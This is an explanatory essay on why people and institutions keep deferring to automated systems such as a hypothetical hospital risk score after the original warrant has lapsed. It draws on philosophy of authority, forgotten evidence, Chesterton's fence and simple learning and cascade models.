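# Why people and institutions keep deferring to automated systems after the original reasons have lapsed

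## What it means for deference to outlast its reasons

People and institutions often let a formula, an expert system or an algorithm make decisions for them. They usually start because the system has a good track record or costs less than the people who did the work before. The practice can continue after that reason stops being true, or after everyone who knew the reason has left.

In a hypothetical hospital, managers run a trial in 2012 of a score that uses a patient's pulse, blood pressure and a few blood tests to estimate the risk of a sudden decline overnight. Staff who use the score catch more patients at risk in time than nurses who rely on their own judgement, so the hospital adopts it. Doctors then visit only patients who score 7 or more. Fourteen years later, the patients are older and take more medicines, the supplier has replaced the software twice, and the doctor who ran the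 trial has retired. The threshold is still 7, and if a new nurse asks why, the ward manager answers that somebody validated it.

It is unclear from this story whether the hospital is making a mistake, because the score may still be more accurate than the nurses. To find out what has gone wrong, if anything has, we need to distinguish several things that people often lump together as "trusting the computer."

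### Deference, reliance and trust

Deference means letting a system's output settle a decision in place of one's own judgement. The ward defers if it decides who gets the visit by the number 7 alone. A doctor who reads the score, examines the patient and weighs both is using the score without deferring to it. The philosopher Benjamin Lange draws a similar distinction in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), between outputs that replace a person's own reasons and outputs that join them as one reason among others. A decision can still be deferred when a person signs it off. *Types of handoff to AIs*, a draft posted on the forum LessWrong, counts a decision as handed over when a person is still "in the loop" but in practice does whatever the AI recommends. Some writers on AI safety use the word much more broadly. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, deferring means having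 AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions.

Reliance is the observable behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever one thinks of the system. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define its level as a conditional probability:

γ = Pr[ a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H ]

In this formula, a is the final decision, y_AI is the system's recommendation, and y_H is the decision the human would have made alone. The formula leaves out cases where y_AI and y_H agree, because those cases don't show which one the person followed. It also requires the human to make their own prediction. Nobody on the invented ward does this any more, so an auditor could not calculate γ from the hospital's records and would first have to ask the nurses to start judging patients again.

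Trust is the attitude of expecting a system to perform well. In the standard treatment, *Trust in automation* (2004), the engineers Lee and See place trust in a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Trust guides reliance in their account but does not determine it, because other factors can intervene before a person acts. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. A person may also have to rely on a system they trust little, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists motives for relying that don't require much trust, including saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk, and adds the influence of organisations that treat AI systems as authoritative.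 If the hospital's nurses reported low trust in the score in a survey, that would therefore not show that they had stopped following it.

### Warrant as a comparison

Warrant is the set of facts that make deferring better than the best available alternative, costs included. As a sum:

W = (Q_system − Q_alternative) − (C_system − C_alternative)

Q is the quality of the decisions and C is the cost of making them, both measured in the same unit. Deferring is warranted while W is above zero. Suppose that 100 patients a year suddenly get worse. Staff using the score catch 80 of them in time, while nurses judging alone would catch 70. The extra money spent on the score would be enough to catch 4 patients by other means. Then W = 80 − 70 − 4 = 6, so the hospital is warranted in deferring.

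A system's accuracy alone cannot settle whether deference to it has outlasted its reasons. Guo and colleagues compare human-AI teams with the higher of the payoffs that the human and the AI would each get alone. In their extreme case, neither has any information about the truth, so following the AI always, never or half the time works equally badly. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, found a milder version in a simulation of people who could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. On hard tasks, unchecked use of wrong answers was more than twice as high with a weak AI as with a strong one (0.280 against 0.119 on Biswas's scale). But the loss compared with the best possible choice was smaller with the weak AI (0.167 against 0.441), because working alone would also have gone badly.

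A system's individual mistakes do not show that deferring to it is no longer justified. Biswas gives the example of an AI whose answers are right 80% of the time, half right 10% and wrong 10%, where always accepting them is the best available policy. A perfectly informed user who follows that policy will still score 0.15 on the overreliance measure.

Warrant lapses when deferring is no longer better than the best alternative. This can happen because the system gets worse. For example, if an update changes how the hospital's software fills in a missing blood test, and the wards then catch 72 patients instead of 80, W falls to 72 − 70 − 4 = −2.

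A system's performance can also fall when nobody has touched the software, because the world has changed. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a model that classifies medical samples well when they resemble its training data and poorly when they have features that were rare there, although its task looks the same in both cases. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) warns that a usually reliable model may confidently predict a low risk of cancer in an unfamiliar case, and that a busy clinician may not question it.

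Warrant can also lapse because a better alternative appears. Imagine that the hospital buys bedside monitors for some other purpose, and nurses who watch them catch 78 patients without the score. The score still catches 80, exactly as in the trial, yet 80 − 78 − 4 = −2. A hospital that audits only the accuracy of its score will never notice. (The alternative can get worse, too, through skill loss, the decline of human ability at a task that a system now does.)

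People may also put the system to a new use. For example, managers short of beds start sending home every patient who scores below 3. The trial compared ways of deciding which patients a doctor should see at night, so it provides no evidence about who can safely go home, and every term in the sum must be measured again.

Lange's conditions for withholding or revisiting deference address part of this problem. A user should reconsider if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, if evidence points to bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. These conditions apply when someone is considering a particular question. The bedside monitors would meet none of them until somebody tried making the decision without the score.

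### How people forget a reason

A forgotten justification is a reason for deferring that nobody now in charge can state or look up, whether or not it still holds. When the doctor who ran the hospital's trial retires, managers can still look up the reason if they can find a report of the trial. They can't if the only report was in a folder on a computer that the hospital has since thrown away. A second hospital may have copied the score from the first after a conversation at a conference, without anyone writing down why.

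People often forget only part of the original reasons for deferring, and what they still remember can mislead them. The ward manager remembers that somebody validated the score, but not which patients and which version the validation covered, or what the score was compared with. Anyone would need those details to notice that the reasons had lapsed.

A new reason may also replace the old one. In *The Common Law* (1881), the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that legal rules very commonly outlast the needs that produced them, and that "ingenious minds" then look for a policy that would explain them. One of his examples is the rule that the owner of a fierce animal must pay for the damage it does after escaping, even if the owner was not negligent in letting it escape. Jurists of Holmes's time explained this by the owner's earlier heedlessness in keeping such an animal. Holmes traced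 the liability to Greek and early Roman procedures for taking vengeance on the animal itself, which the owner could prevent by paying.

The invented hospital's managers might likewise come to defend the score by saying that it keeps the wards consistent. That may be true, and it may even be a sufficient reason to keep using the score, but it is not why the hospital adopted it, and the trial did not test for consistency. A confident explanation of why people follow a system is therefore weak evidence that anyone remembers the original reason.

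The literature on trust in AI uses "warrant" in a competing sense, but draws the same distinction. There, trust is "warranted" only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted in this sense. A nurse who believes in the score only because the manager does may still be right to follow it.

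### Four situations and a test

Whether the warrant holds is a separate question from whether anyone remembers the reason, so there are four possible situations. Traffic lights, simple automated systems that drivers defer to many times a day, provide an example of each. Engineers already speak of "warrants" for traffic lights, which the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) defines as the minimum conditions under which installing one might be justified.

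| | Someone in charge can state or look up the reason | Nobody in charge can state or look up the reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Warrant holds** | The light stands at a busy junction, and the city has the traffic counts on file. | The light protects a blind bend. The study vanished in an office move, but without the light crashes would rise. |
| **Warrant has lapsed** | The light served a factory that has closed. The engineers know this, but residents want to keep it. | The factory has closed, the file is gone, and drivers still wait at red for lorries that no longer come. |

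Forgetting a reason and the reason lapsing are independent, in the sense that either can happen without the other. Shredding the file that explains why a traffic light was installed doesn't change the traffic, and the file still exists if the factory that the light was installed for closes. The two probably tend to occur together, because both become more likely with time and forgetting makes a lapse harder to see. An engineer who doesn't know that the light was there for the factory has no reason to think of it when the factory closes.

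Only the bottom right cell describes the full phenomenon. Holmes thought it worse than forgetting alone. In "The Path of the Law" (1897), excerpted by the quotation site WIST (2009), he called it revolting to have no better reason for a rule than its age, and "still more revolting" if its grounds have vanished and it persists from "blind imitation of the past". Whether deference with a forgotten reason is always irrational is a philosophical question, but the blind bend and the practice of traffic engineers both suggest some caution. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Removal of Traffic Signals* warns that a junction that meets none of the warrants for a light may meet one after the light is removed, because crashes or delays increase. Texas engineers therefore flash or cover a light for at least 90 days before removing it, and leave the poles standing even longer.

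The bottom left cell is a different problem, a form of lock-in, in which deference continues because it is hard to end or because nothing prompts a review. California's transport department, Caltrans (2026), tells engineers to consider removing a traffic light if changes in traffic have ended the need for it, so people can recognize that the original reason has lapsed. But *902.2 Traffic Control Signals (MUTCD Chapter 4B)*, from Missouri's transport department (MoDOT), lists public misperceptions among the greatest obstacles to removing one.

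Lock-in does not prove that warrant has lapsed. If retraining every ward would cost more than a better score would be worth, the hospital is right to keep the old one, even though it would not choose it today. The case is harder when the people who would pay for the change are not the ones who suffer from the bad decisions. The hospital's computing department may then have good reason to keep a score that the patients would be better off without. The prompt is most likely to be missing where people lack ground-truth feedback, meaning they do not learn afterwards whether the system's output was right.

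Four questions sort real cases:

1. Did the warrant once hold?
2. Has it lapsed?
3. Have the people in charge forgotten the reason?
4. Does deference continue?

Deference that may have outlasted its reasons raises four questions, each of which needs its own evidence. An early trial or track record can show whether the system was once worth following. Checking whether it still is requires revalidation, which means testing its performance on current cases, and a measure of how well the best alternative performs. Asking managers and searching the files can reveal whether the original reasons have been forgotten. Records of use show whether people still follow the system and, ideally, how often they overrule it.

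If the answer to any of these questions is "no", the case is not one of deference outlasting its reasons. The institution may have bought a bad system that never warranted deference, or the problem may have resolved itself because deference has stopped. For the invented hospital, the answer is "yes" to the first and fourth questions and nearly "yes" to the third, but nobody knows the answer to the second.

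### Automation bias

Automation bias, the best-known term in this area, is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence that is available and correct. It differs from deference that outlasts its reasons. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and co-authors that covers two kinds of error: commission errors, in which a person wrongly follows the machine's recommendation, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not detect it. Lee and See recount a case much like an omission error, in which the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

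*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of how large the effect can be. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 images, to build the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

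These radiologists had the contrary evidence on the screen. They had also just seen the system make 10 correct suggestions, so they had a reason to believe it and no time to forget that reason. Automation bias occurs in a single decision like theirs, and it can affect people who have good, fully documented reasons to use a system. A practice that has outlasted its reasons continues for years and may not involve automation bias. On the hypothetical ward, each nurse could act sensibly on everything visible that night, and the hospital could still be using the wrong score.

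The two can reinforce each other, however. A clinician who dismisses a sign that contradicts the score makes an error with that patient and also discards evidence that might have led someone to ask whether the score still works.

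## Philosophical arguments on deferring when the reasons are forgotten

A nurse who follows a risk score because "somebody validated it" is doing something ordinary. Patients take tablets whose chemistry they could not explain, and most people who know the age of the Earth have never looked at the evidence for it. Philosophers have argued for decades about when it is rational to defer to someone else's judgement. Their arguments are relevant to cases like the traffic light at the blind bend, which still prevents crashes although nobody can say why it is there.

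### Raz's test of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wanted to explain how it could be rational to do something because someone else says so. His answer in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) was the normal justification thesis, which holds that an authority is legitimate for you if you are likely to comply better with the reasons you already have by accepting its directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Raz added, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains, that authorities should base their directives on those same reasons. His pre-emption thesis holds that a directive excludes and replaces the reasons behind it, so that people no longer weigh those reasons themselves.

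Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates Raz's theory with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who sees no harm in a floating slide should still follow the ban if the board is better placed to run the marina, because the board has already considered the arguments on both sides. Raz calls such a rule opaque, meaning that a complete statement of it does not show what is good about following it. He therefore does not expect members to know or remember why the club bans water toys, but they do need some reason to think that the board manages the marina well.

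Raz's test is close to the comparison that defines warrant, and an authority has to keep passing it. The hospital's score loses its authority once the nurses would do better without it, however good the trial in 2012 was. But Raz compares following an authority only with acting on one's own judgement. An old score could pass his test even though a newer score would do better, and the warrant for following the old one would then have lapsed.

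Raz restated the theory in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) and kept a second condition, that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. Even if government psychologists might pick better friends for someone than that person would, they would still have no right to do so.

Raz also required that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Forgetting the reasons for deferring therefore matters even while deferring is still justified. The light at the blind bend prevents crashes, but the city can't know that until an engineer studies the junction again. A new study would meet Raz's condition as well as the lost one, since he doesn't require people to remember the original reasons. Placani doubts that people can often meet even this condition. She argues that passing Raz's test gives them a reason to act as if the authority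 were legitimate, which is less than a reason to believe that it is.

Much of the dispute about Raz's thesis concerns the duty to obey. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that a client does not owe a financial adviser obedience, even if the client would earn more by obeying. Nobody owes obedience to software either, so for automated systems the thesis is most useful as a test of when it is sensible to follow them.

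### How pre-emption can hide a lapse

The main argument for pre-emption is about track records. Suppose a nurse and a score each make 100 yes-or-no judgements about the same patients. Both are right on 68 and both are wrong on 8. They disagree on the other 24, where the score is right 17 times and the nurse 7 times. The nurse gets 75 right in total and the score gets 85, so a nurse who always follows the score also gets 85. If the nurse instead overrules it in half of the disagreements, with no skill at picking which half, the expected result is 68 + 8.5 + 3.5 = 80. Overruling gives better results than always following the score only if the nurse is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it.

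The argument depends on a real track record, which is often missing. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of studies that claimed AI had outperformed clinicians. Only a tiny fraction of those studies had a design that could support the claim.

Pre-emption creates a problem later on, even when the score has a good track record. If the patients change and the 24 disagreements now split the other way, with the nurse right on 17 and the score on 7, following the score gives 10 fewer correct judgements in every 100 than following the nurse. A nurse who learns how the patients fared may notice that the score errs more than it used to. But a nurse who no longer makes independent judgements has nothing to compare with the score, and so cannot discover that the nurse's own judgement would now be better.

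Raz offers a partial answer by defining an exclusionary reason as a reason not to *act* on certain considerations, which leaves people free to think about them. The nurse could write down a judgement before looking at the score, follow the score anyway, and compare the judgements with the scores at the end of the year. This respects pre-emption and would expose the lapse, but it takes time, and the hospital may have adopted the score to save time.

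Raz allowed some exceptions to pre-emption. In his example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator may ignore the ruling if the arbitrator was drunk or had taken a bribe, or if important new evidence turns up. They may not reopen the arguments that the arbitrator has already heard. Raz also answered the charge that it is irrational to ignore the facts of a particular case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replied that people should look out for clear cases in which to override a rule and ignore the rest.

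A mistake can be clear, however, without being large. Raz illustrates this with a long sum. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, though perhaps only slightly. A total that is wrong by thousands may look fine until someone adds the numbers again. Lapses of warrant are mostly of this second kind. In the nurse example, the ten extra errors look like the errors the score always made, and no single patient's case would strike the nurse as a clear exception. An exception for clear mistakes therefore protects people from absurd outputs but does very little about gradual decline.

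Gur (2018), in *Legal Directives and Practical Reasons*, argues that the exceptions also undermine the theory. Even competent authorities sometimes direct people to do things so wrong that they must refuse, and nobody can list all such cases in advance. To recognise one, a person has to judge how strong the reasons against complying are, and those are the reasons that pre-emption was supposed to exclude. Gur recommends a settled disposition to comply that sufficiently strong reasons can still overcome, because common biases would lead people astray if they weighed everything afresh each time. For an automated system, this would mean following it by habit while continuing to notice reasons not to.

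### Experts and beliefs

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended pre-emption from actions to beliefs in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argues that once you realise an authority believes something, you should believe it too, and the fact that the authority believes it should replace all your earlier reasons for or against. McMyler, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power*, observes that in her first cases nobody tells anyone else what they believe. It is enough that I trust the way another person forms beliefs on a subject more than my own. The view is therefore easy to adapt to a score, which is not an opinion but is produced by a method that can be better or worse than a nurse's.

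In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger objects to Zagzebski's thesis by pointing to cases in which a person and an authority already agree. Suppose a doctor has worked out from the symptoms that a patient has an infection, and an expert then confirms it. Under Zagzebski's thesis, the doctor should replace the symptoms with the expert's agreement as the reason for the belief. The belief is no less likely to be true, but the doctor now understands less about why it is true. If a profession reasoned like this for a generation, its members would routinely forget the justifications for their beliefs.

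Jennifer Lackey raises other objections. Someone who has set aside all their own reasons has no grounds to reject an outrageous claim. Pre-emption can also trap people in corrupt communities, because members raised to trust a bad authority have to discount any evidence against it. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey adds the case of experts who exploit the people who trust them, and who can vouch for behaviour that should raise suspicion. Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers, whose word people weigh along with everything else they know.

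Grundmann, who defends pre-emption, grants in *Preemptive Authority* that many people, including most philosophers, think an obviously false statement is an excellent reason to doubt the expert who made it. But he argues that true expert judgements often sound outrageous to laypeople, so a layperson who rejects whatever sounds absurd will reject much that is true. The same applies to a hospital's risk scores. The hospital gains nothing if they only confirm what the nurses already think, and the most valuable scores are the surprising ones that turn out to be right.

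Grundmann's argument is strong for a single surprising output, which could be an insight, but weaker for a pattern of them. If bizarre results become twice as common after a software update, even someone with no medical knowledge has reason to ask for a test of the system.

### Forgotten evidence

People often lose track of the evidence for their beliefs. In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman imagines a student, Karen, who learns from an aptitude test that she is gifted in music and weak in history. Her past marks do not fit these results, so she concludes that the history course must have been easy. Days later she hears that the test results belonged to someone else. By then her beliefs about herself are connected to many others, and she may not realise how much of what she believes depended on the test.

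Harman contrasts two rules for beliefs whose original reasons have been forgotten. Under the first, you should drop any belief that you do not associate with an adequate justification. Under the second, you should drop a belief only when you positively believe that your reasons for it are no good. Harman defends the second rule because people do not keep track of where their beliefs come from, and trying to would clutter their minds. The first rule would therefore require them to give up nearly everything they believe.

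The second rule suits a hospital badly. If nobody remembers why the ward follows the score, nobody can discover that the reason was poor, and the ward will follow the score indefinitely. A hospital also can't use limited memory as an excuse, because it can store the trial report, the software version and a description of the patients for almost nothing, although someone still has to find time to read them.

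Alvin Goldman's example in "Internalism Exposed" (1999) is simpler. Sally read in a reputable newspaper that broccoli is good for her. She still believes it but has forgotten where she learned it. Most philosophers agree that her belief is justified and disagree about why. The preservationist answer draws on Tyler Burge's "Content Preservation" (1993), in which memory carries a belief forward without serving as new evidence for it:

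1. Sally's belief was justified when she formed it.
2. Memory preserves a belief together with whatever justification it had.
3. Sally has since learned nothing that counts against it.
4. So the belief is still justified, even though she cannot say what justified it.

Evidentialists, among them Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, start from what Sally has now:

1. Whether a belief is justified depends on the evidence the person has at the time.
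2. Sally no longer has the newspaper article as evidence.
3. She does have other evidence, such as a clear sense of remembering and the knowledge that her memory is usually right about things like this.
4. So the belief is justified, on different grounds from before.

The two answers differ if Sally read about broccoli in an unreliable tabloid. On the preservationist view, her belief was never justified, and forgetting the source does not make it so. On the evidentialist view, her present evidence is the same as if she had read the good newspaper, so she is equally justified in both cases.

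Under preservationism, if the 2012 trial was sound, the ward could still be justified in believing what the trial supported, even with the report gone. But the trial supported only the belief that the score beat the nurses of 2012 on the patients of 2012. Unlike broccoli, which has stayed much the same since Sally read about it, the hospital has changed, with older patients and new software. The belief that the score works now is therefore a different one, which no trial ever supported.

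Evidentialism raises the practical question of how often the hospital's forgotten practices turn out to be sound when someone checks. Managers could pick ten old thresholds at random and revalidate them. If nine still worked, the managers would have decent evidence for leaving the others alone for a while. But if only four did, "somebody validated it" would no longer be a good reason to trust the rest. Without such a sample, the ward manager's confidence resembles Sally's sense of remembering, except that Sally has a lifetime of experience with her own memory.

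### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

C. Thi Nguyen, in "Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude" (2022), argues that trust often consists in not asking questions, whereas these arguments assume that people ask whether they are justified in deferring. Trust in his sense is stronger than expecting a system to perform well. A climber who thinks a rope will probably hold may still worry about it on every move, but one who trusts the rope has stopped considering whether it will hold and tends to dismiss the question when it comes up. People can trust ropes, calendars and search engines in this way without believing that these things have any goodwill towards them.

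Nguyen thinks that people need this unquestioning attitude. They have too little time and attention to re-examine everything they depend on, so they treat some outside things almost as parts of themselves, relying on them much as they rely on their own memory or legs. Most of the benefit comes from no longer asking questions, so a climber who checks the rope on every move gains little from trusting it.

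This also explains why trust tends to outlast the reasons for it. Doubts about a rope or a score usually start with small oddities, which trusting people tend to dismiss. Evidence that would have stopped them from trusting in the first place may therefore be too weak to make them stop later. On Nguyen's account, a sudden failure can still make people question their trust, and they then often feel betrayed, even by an object. His account predicts that trust will survive slow decline better than dramatic failure, but it is an analysis of a concept, and only experiments could show how large the difference is.

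For everyday machines the attitude does little harm, because experience corrects it. Lack and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine that works only half the time, whose owner will soon stop trusting it. Errors in a chatbot's answer are harder to notice. Lack and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI-written search summaries click through to check the source. That figure fits Nguyen's description, though many of those people may have reasonably judged that the answer did not matter much.

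### Chesterton's fence and the cassava cooks

Some writers argue that people should respect practices they cannot explain. In *The Thing* (1929), the English essayist G. K. Chesterton imagines a fence across a road. One reformer sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser one forbids this until the first has found out what the fence is for. Chesterton reasons that someone took the trouble to build the fence and presumably had a reason, and that a person who does not know the reason cannot judge whether it was a bad one or has lapsed.

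Chesterton's principle requires anyone who wants to remove a fence to find out first why it was built. A reformer who learns that it was meant to keep in cattle that are long gone may take it down. But if the reason is impossible to find, the principle, read strictly, makes the fence permanent, and the practices that nobody can explain become the hardest to remove. The Texan engineers' habit of covering a traffic light for 90 days before removing it avoids this problem, because it tests what the light does without anyone having to learn why it was put there.

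The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives a stronger argument in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), because the people in his example would do worse if they insisted on understanding the practice they follow. Bitter cassava, a root that feeds many people in the Amazon, contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink and leave the rest for two more days before baking it. They cannot say why all these steps are necessary.

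A clever cook might test whether the slow steps are needed by skipping them. Boiling alone removes cassava's bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so the cook would save hours of work and see no harm to the family. The remaining poison does its damage over years, causing goitre and nerve disease that nobody would connect with the change in cooking. Henrich notes that the Portuguese brought cassava to Africa without the Amazonian methods, and that chronic cyanide poisoning was still a health problem there centuries later. A cook who follows the tradition without knowing the reason for it is better off than one who experiments, so by Raz's test the tradition has legitimate authority over both.

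This argument seems weaker for software. The cassava routine deserves respect because of how it developed. Over many generations, households prepared the root in slightly different ways, and routines that kept people healthier had time to spread while the plant's chemistry stayed the same. Researchers have produced small-scale traditions of this kind in the laboratory. The hospital's score has been in use for only fourteen years, and the software has changed twice in that time. Managers have probably renewed it because of its price or the trouble of switching, neither of which has much to do with whether patients survive.

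Parts of old software resemble the cassava routine. An odd line in a payroll program may be there because the program failed one night in 1998, and a programmer who deletes it may bring the failure back. Programs can accumulate such repairs quickly, so long use is some evidence that a program will not crash. But programmers repair the failures that people notice. When a score misses a few more patients each year, nothing crashes, so nobody fixes it. The cassava routine protects people against this kind of slow, invisible harm, which long use of a program is least likely to prevent.

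A defender of AI systems could reply that training compresses generations of trial and error. Developers repeatedly adjust a model and keep the changes that reduce its errors, and the result may work well although nobody can explain it. The parallel is fair up to the model's release, but training selects for success on the outcome the developers measured, in the cases they had collected. If the hospital's patients later change, the model may stop working well, just as a village's recipe may fail on a different plant.

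Lack and colleagues set a stricter standard than Henrich's example would support. They regard a tool as a legitimate authority only while its users understand what it can and cannot do. For example, a researcher may let a chatbot summarise chosen articles if the researcher knows that it does not check whether the articles are true. The cassava cooks would fail this standard, yet they would be right to carry on, because generations of cooks tested their method by its results. Users of a new system that has had no such test need some understanding of its limits instead.

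### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

Lange extends the debate about experts to AI, arguing that the standard objections to pre-emption become stronger when the authority is a machine. A system with an impressive record can seem infallible, so users may assume that it has already taken into account something only they know. Many AI systems give no sign when a question is beyond their competence, whereas human experts hesitate or contradict themselves. And a doctor who gives up their own reasoning for an unexplained output gets no other reasoning in return.

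Lange therefore wants outputs to add to the user's own reasons rather than replace them. Under his rule, users defer by default unless one of his conditions for reconsidering applies, such as a recurring error. This is closer to pre-emption than it first appears, because when none of the conditions applies, Lange's user and a preemptionist do the same thing. The difference is whether the user would notice when a condition does apply, which takes skill. Lange expects his approach to limit skill loss because users have to stay alert, but he offers no evidence that they will, and someone who finds a reason to overrule the system once a year gets very little practice.

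Lange addresses forgotten justifications by restricting which systems deserve deference in the first place, rather than by including them in his conditions for reconsidering. A system must have shown sustained accuracy in its domain, come with a way to keep checking its reliability, and let users detect when they should reconsider. Lange concludes that few current systems qualify, though some narrow tools for reading medical images come close. The hospital's score would fail even if it still worked perfectly, because nobody is checking it. To justify deferring to the score again, the hospital would need to test it regularly on current patients, but would not need to recover the lost report.

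## Mathematical models of why reliance fails to adjust

A hospital that regularly tests its automated score still has to decide when new results outweigh old ones. Simple arithmetic shows how long a good record can delay that decision. Economists, anthropologists and computer scientists have also modelled people who see no results, who copy each other, or who lose the skill to decide for themselves. Each model depends on an assumption that may be false in a particular workplace.

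### A learner who counts successes

Imagine a clerk who keeps a running average of how often a tool has been right. It was right in 90 of the first 100 cases that the clerk checked. Its accuracy then falls to 60%, while the best alternative is right 75% of the time. After n more checked cases, the clerk can expect the average to be

(90 + 0.6n) / (100 + n)

The clerk's estimate falls below 75% only after more than 100 checks. A clerk who checks one case in ten needs more than 1,000 decisions to reach that point, and a clerk who checks none never reaches it. Starting with 900 successes in 1,000 makes the process take ten times as long, with more than 1,000 further checks, or 10,000 decisions at the one-in-ten rate. People will therefore keep using a tool for longer after it fails if they tested it more thoroughly beforehand.

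In general, the clerk needs more than N(a − b)/(b − c) new checks, where N is the number of old cases, a is the tool's old accuracy, b is the alternative's accuracy and c is the tool's new accuracy. A smaller drop in accuracy takes longer to detect. If the tool had fallen only to 70%, the clerk would have needed 300 new checks instead of 100. But the clerk would also have made fewer extra mistakes per decision, and the two effects cancel out. If the clerk checks one decision in ten, he makes about 150 more mistakes than the alternative would have made, whether the tool has fallen to 60% or to 70%.

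The delay arises because the clerk weights old and new cases equally. A clerk who averaged only the last 50 checked cases would expect the average to drop below 75% after 26 checks, however long the earlier record was. But averaging so few cases causes false alarms. A tool that is right 80% of the time would look worse than the alternative nearly one time in five by chance.

### Results that nobody sees

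The clerk in this example already knows that the alternative is right 75% of the time. If the alternative is the clerk's own judgement, a clerk who always defers cannot learn this, just as the nurse who had stopped making independent judgements could not.

Suppose a tool stays right 80% of the time while new equipment raises the accuracy staff could achieve without it from 75% to 85%. As with the hospital's bedside monitors, no one could detect this improvement from the tool's own record.

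Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who chooses between slot machines and learns only about the one they play. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record so far may never go back to a better one. The remedy is to try the other machine now and then. If staff decided one case in 50 without the tool, managers would need about 200 such cases to tell 85% accuracy from 80% with reasonable confidence, which would take 10,000 decisions. Even if the staff were still at 75%, the experiment would add only about one mistake per 1,000 decisions.

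People often do not learn whether the tool was right. In the simulation by Biswas, users learn whether an AI's answer is right only by checking it, and an unchecked answer leaves a weaker and overly favourable impression. When the AI was poor, trust ended slightly lower if users saw its errors by checking (0.497 on a scale from 0 to 1) than if they did not (0.534). This mechanism does not apply when people learn the outcome without checking, as with a weather forecast. Laboratory experiments have tested how much such feedback helps.

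### Copying other users

People who cannot test a system themselves often look at what others do. In "A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades" (1992), the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this can go wrong even when everyone reasons correctly. In a simplified version of their model, hospitals decide one after another whether to adopt a score that is equally likely to be better or worse than the nurses' judgment. Each hospital runs a small trial that is right 70% of the time. It can see what earlier hospitals decided but not what their trials found. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own trial.

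If the first two hospitals adopt the score, the third can infer that both of their trials were favourable. Even if its own trial is unfavourable, the evidence is two to one in favour, so it adopts the score too. The fourth hospital knows that the third would have adopted the score whatever its trial found, so it learns nothing from the third's decision. It is therefore in the same position as the third, as is every later hospital, and this pattern is called an information cascade. With these numbers, the hospitals cascade to the wrong choice about 16% of the time, whereas a hundred hospitals that pooled their trial results would almost never choose wrongly.

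The cascade depends on hospitals sharing their decisions but not their evidence. The apparently overwhelming agreement is based on only two small trials, so one large published study could end the cascade.

Giuseppe Moscarini, Marco Ottaviani and Lones Smith proved in "Social Learning in a Changing World" (1998) that cascades are only temporary if the better choice changes at random over time. During a cascade, nobody's decision reveals anything new, and the old evidence slowly goes out of date. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the better choice switches between one hospital's decision and the next. After two hospitals adopt the score, the next 26 adopt it regardless of their own trials. By then the first two trials are so old that the 29th hospital gives more weight to its own. If the better choice changes unpredictably enough, no cascade starts.

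This is a good theoretical reason to expect deference to correct itself, but only if people know that evidence goes stale and keep running trials. A manager who treats "somebody validated it" as a permanent fact will never reason like the 29th hospital. Every hospital in the model is also deciding for the first time, and a real hospital that adopted the score years ago may have no occasion to decide again.

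"Does Biology Constrain Culture?" (1988), by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, models a population in which some individuals spend effort learning what works now, and others copy somebody at random without that effort. Copying is advantageous when it is rare, because most of the people available to copy have just learned what works. As copiers become more common, they increasingly copy each other, and after the environment changes they pass on behaviour that no longer works.

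Suppose that the environment changes in 10% of periods, that a change makes all earlier behaviour wrong, and that learning uses up a fifth of the benefit of being right. Learners then score 0.8 out of 1. Copiers score 0.89 if 10% of the population copies, but only 0.47 if 90% does. Copying stops spreading when about 56% copy, because copiers and learners then do equally well. At that point the population does no better than if everybody had learned for themselves, which biologists call Rogers's paradox.

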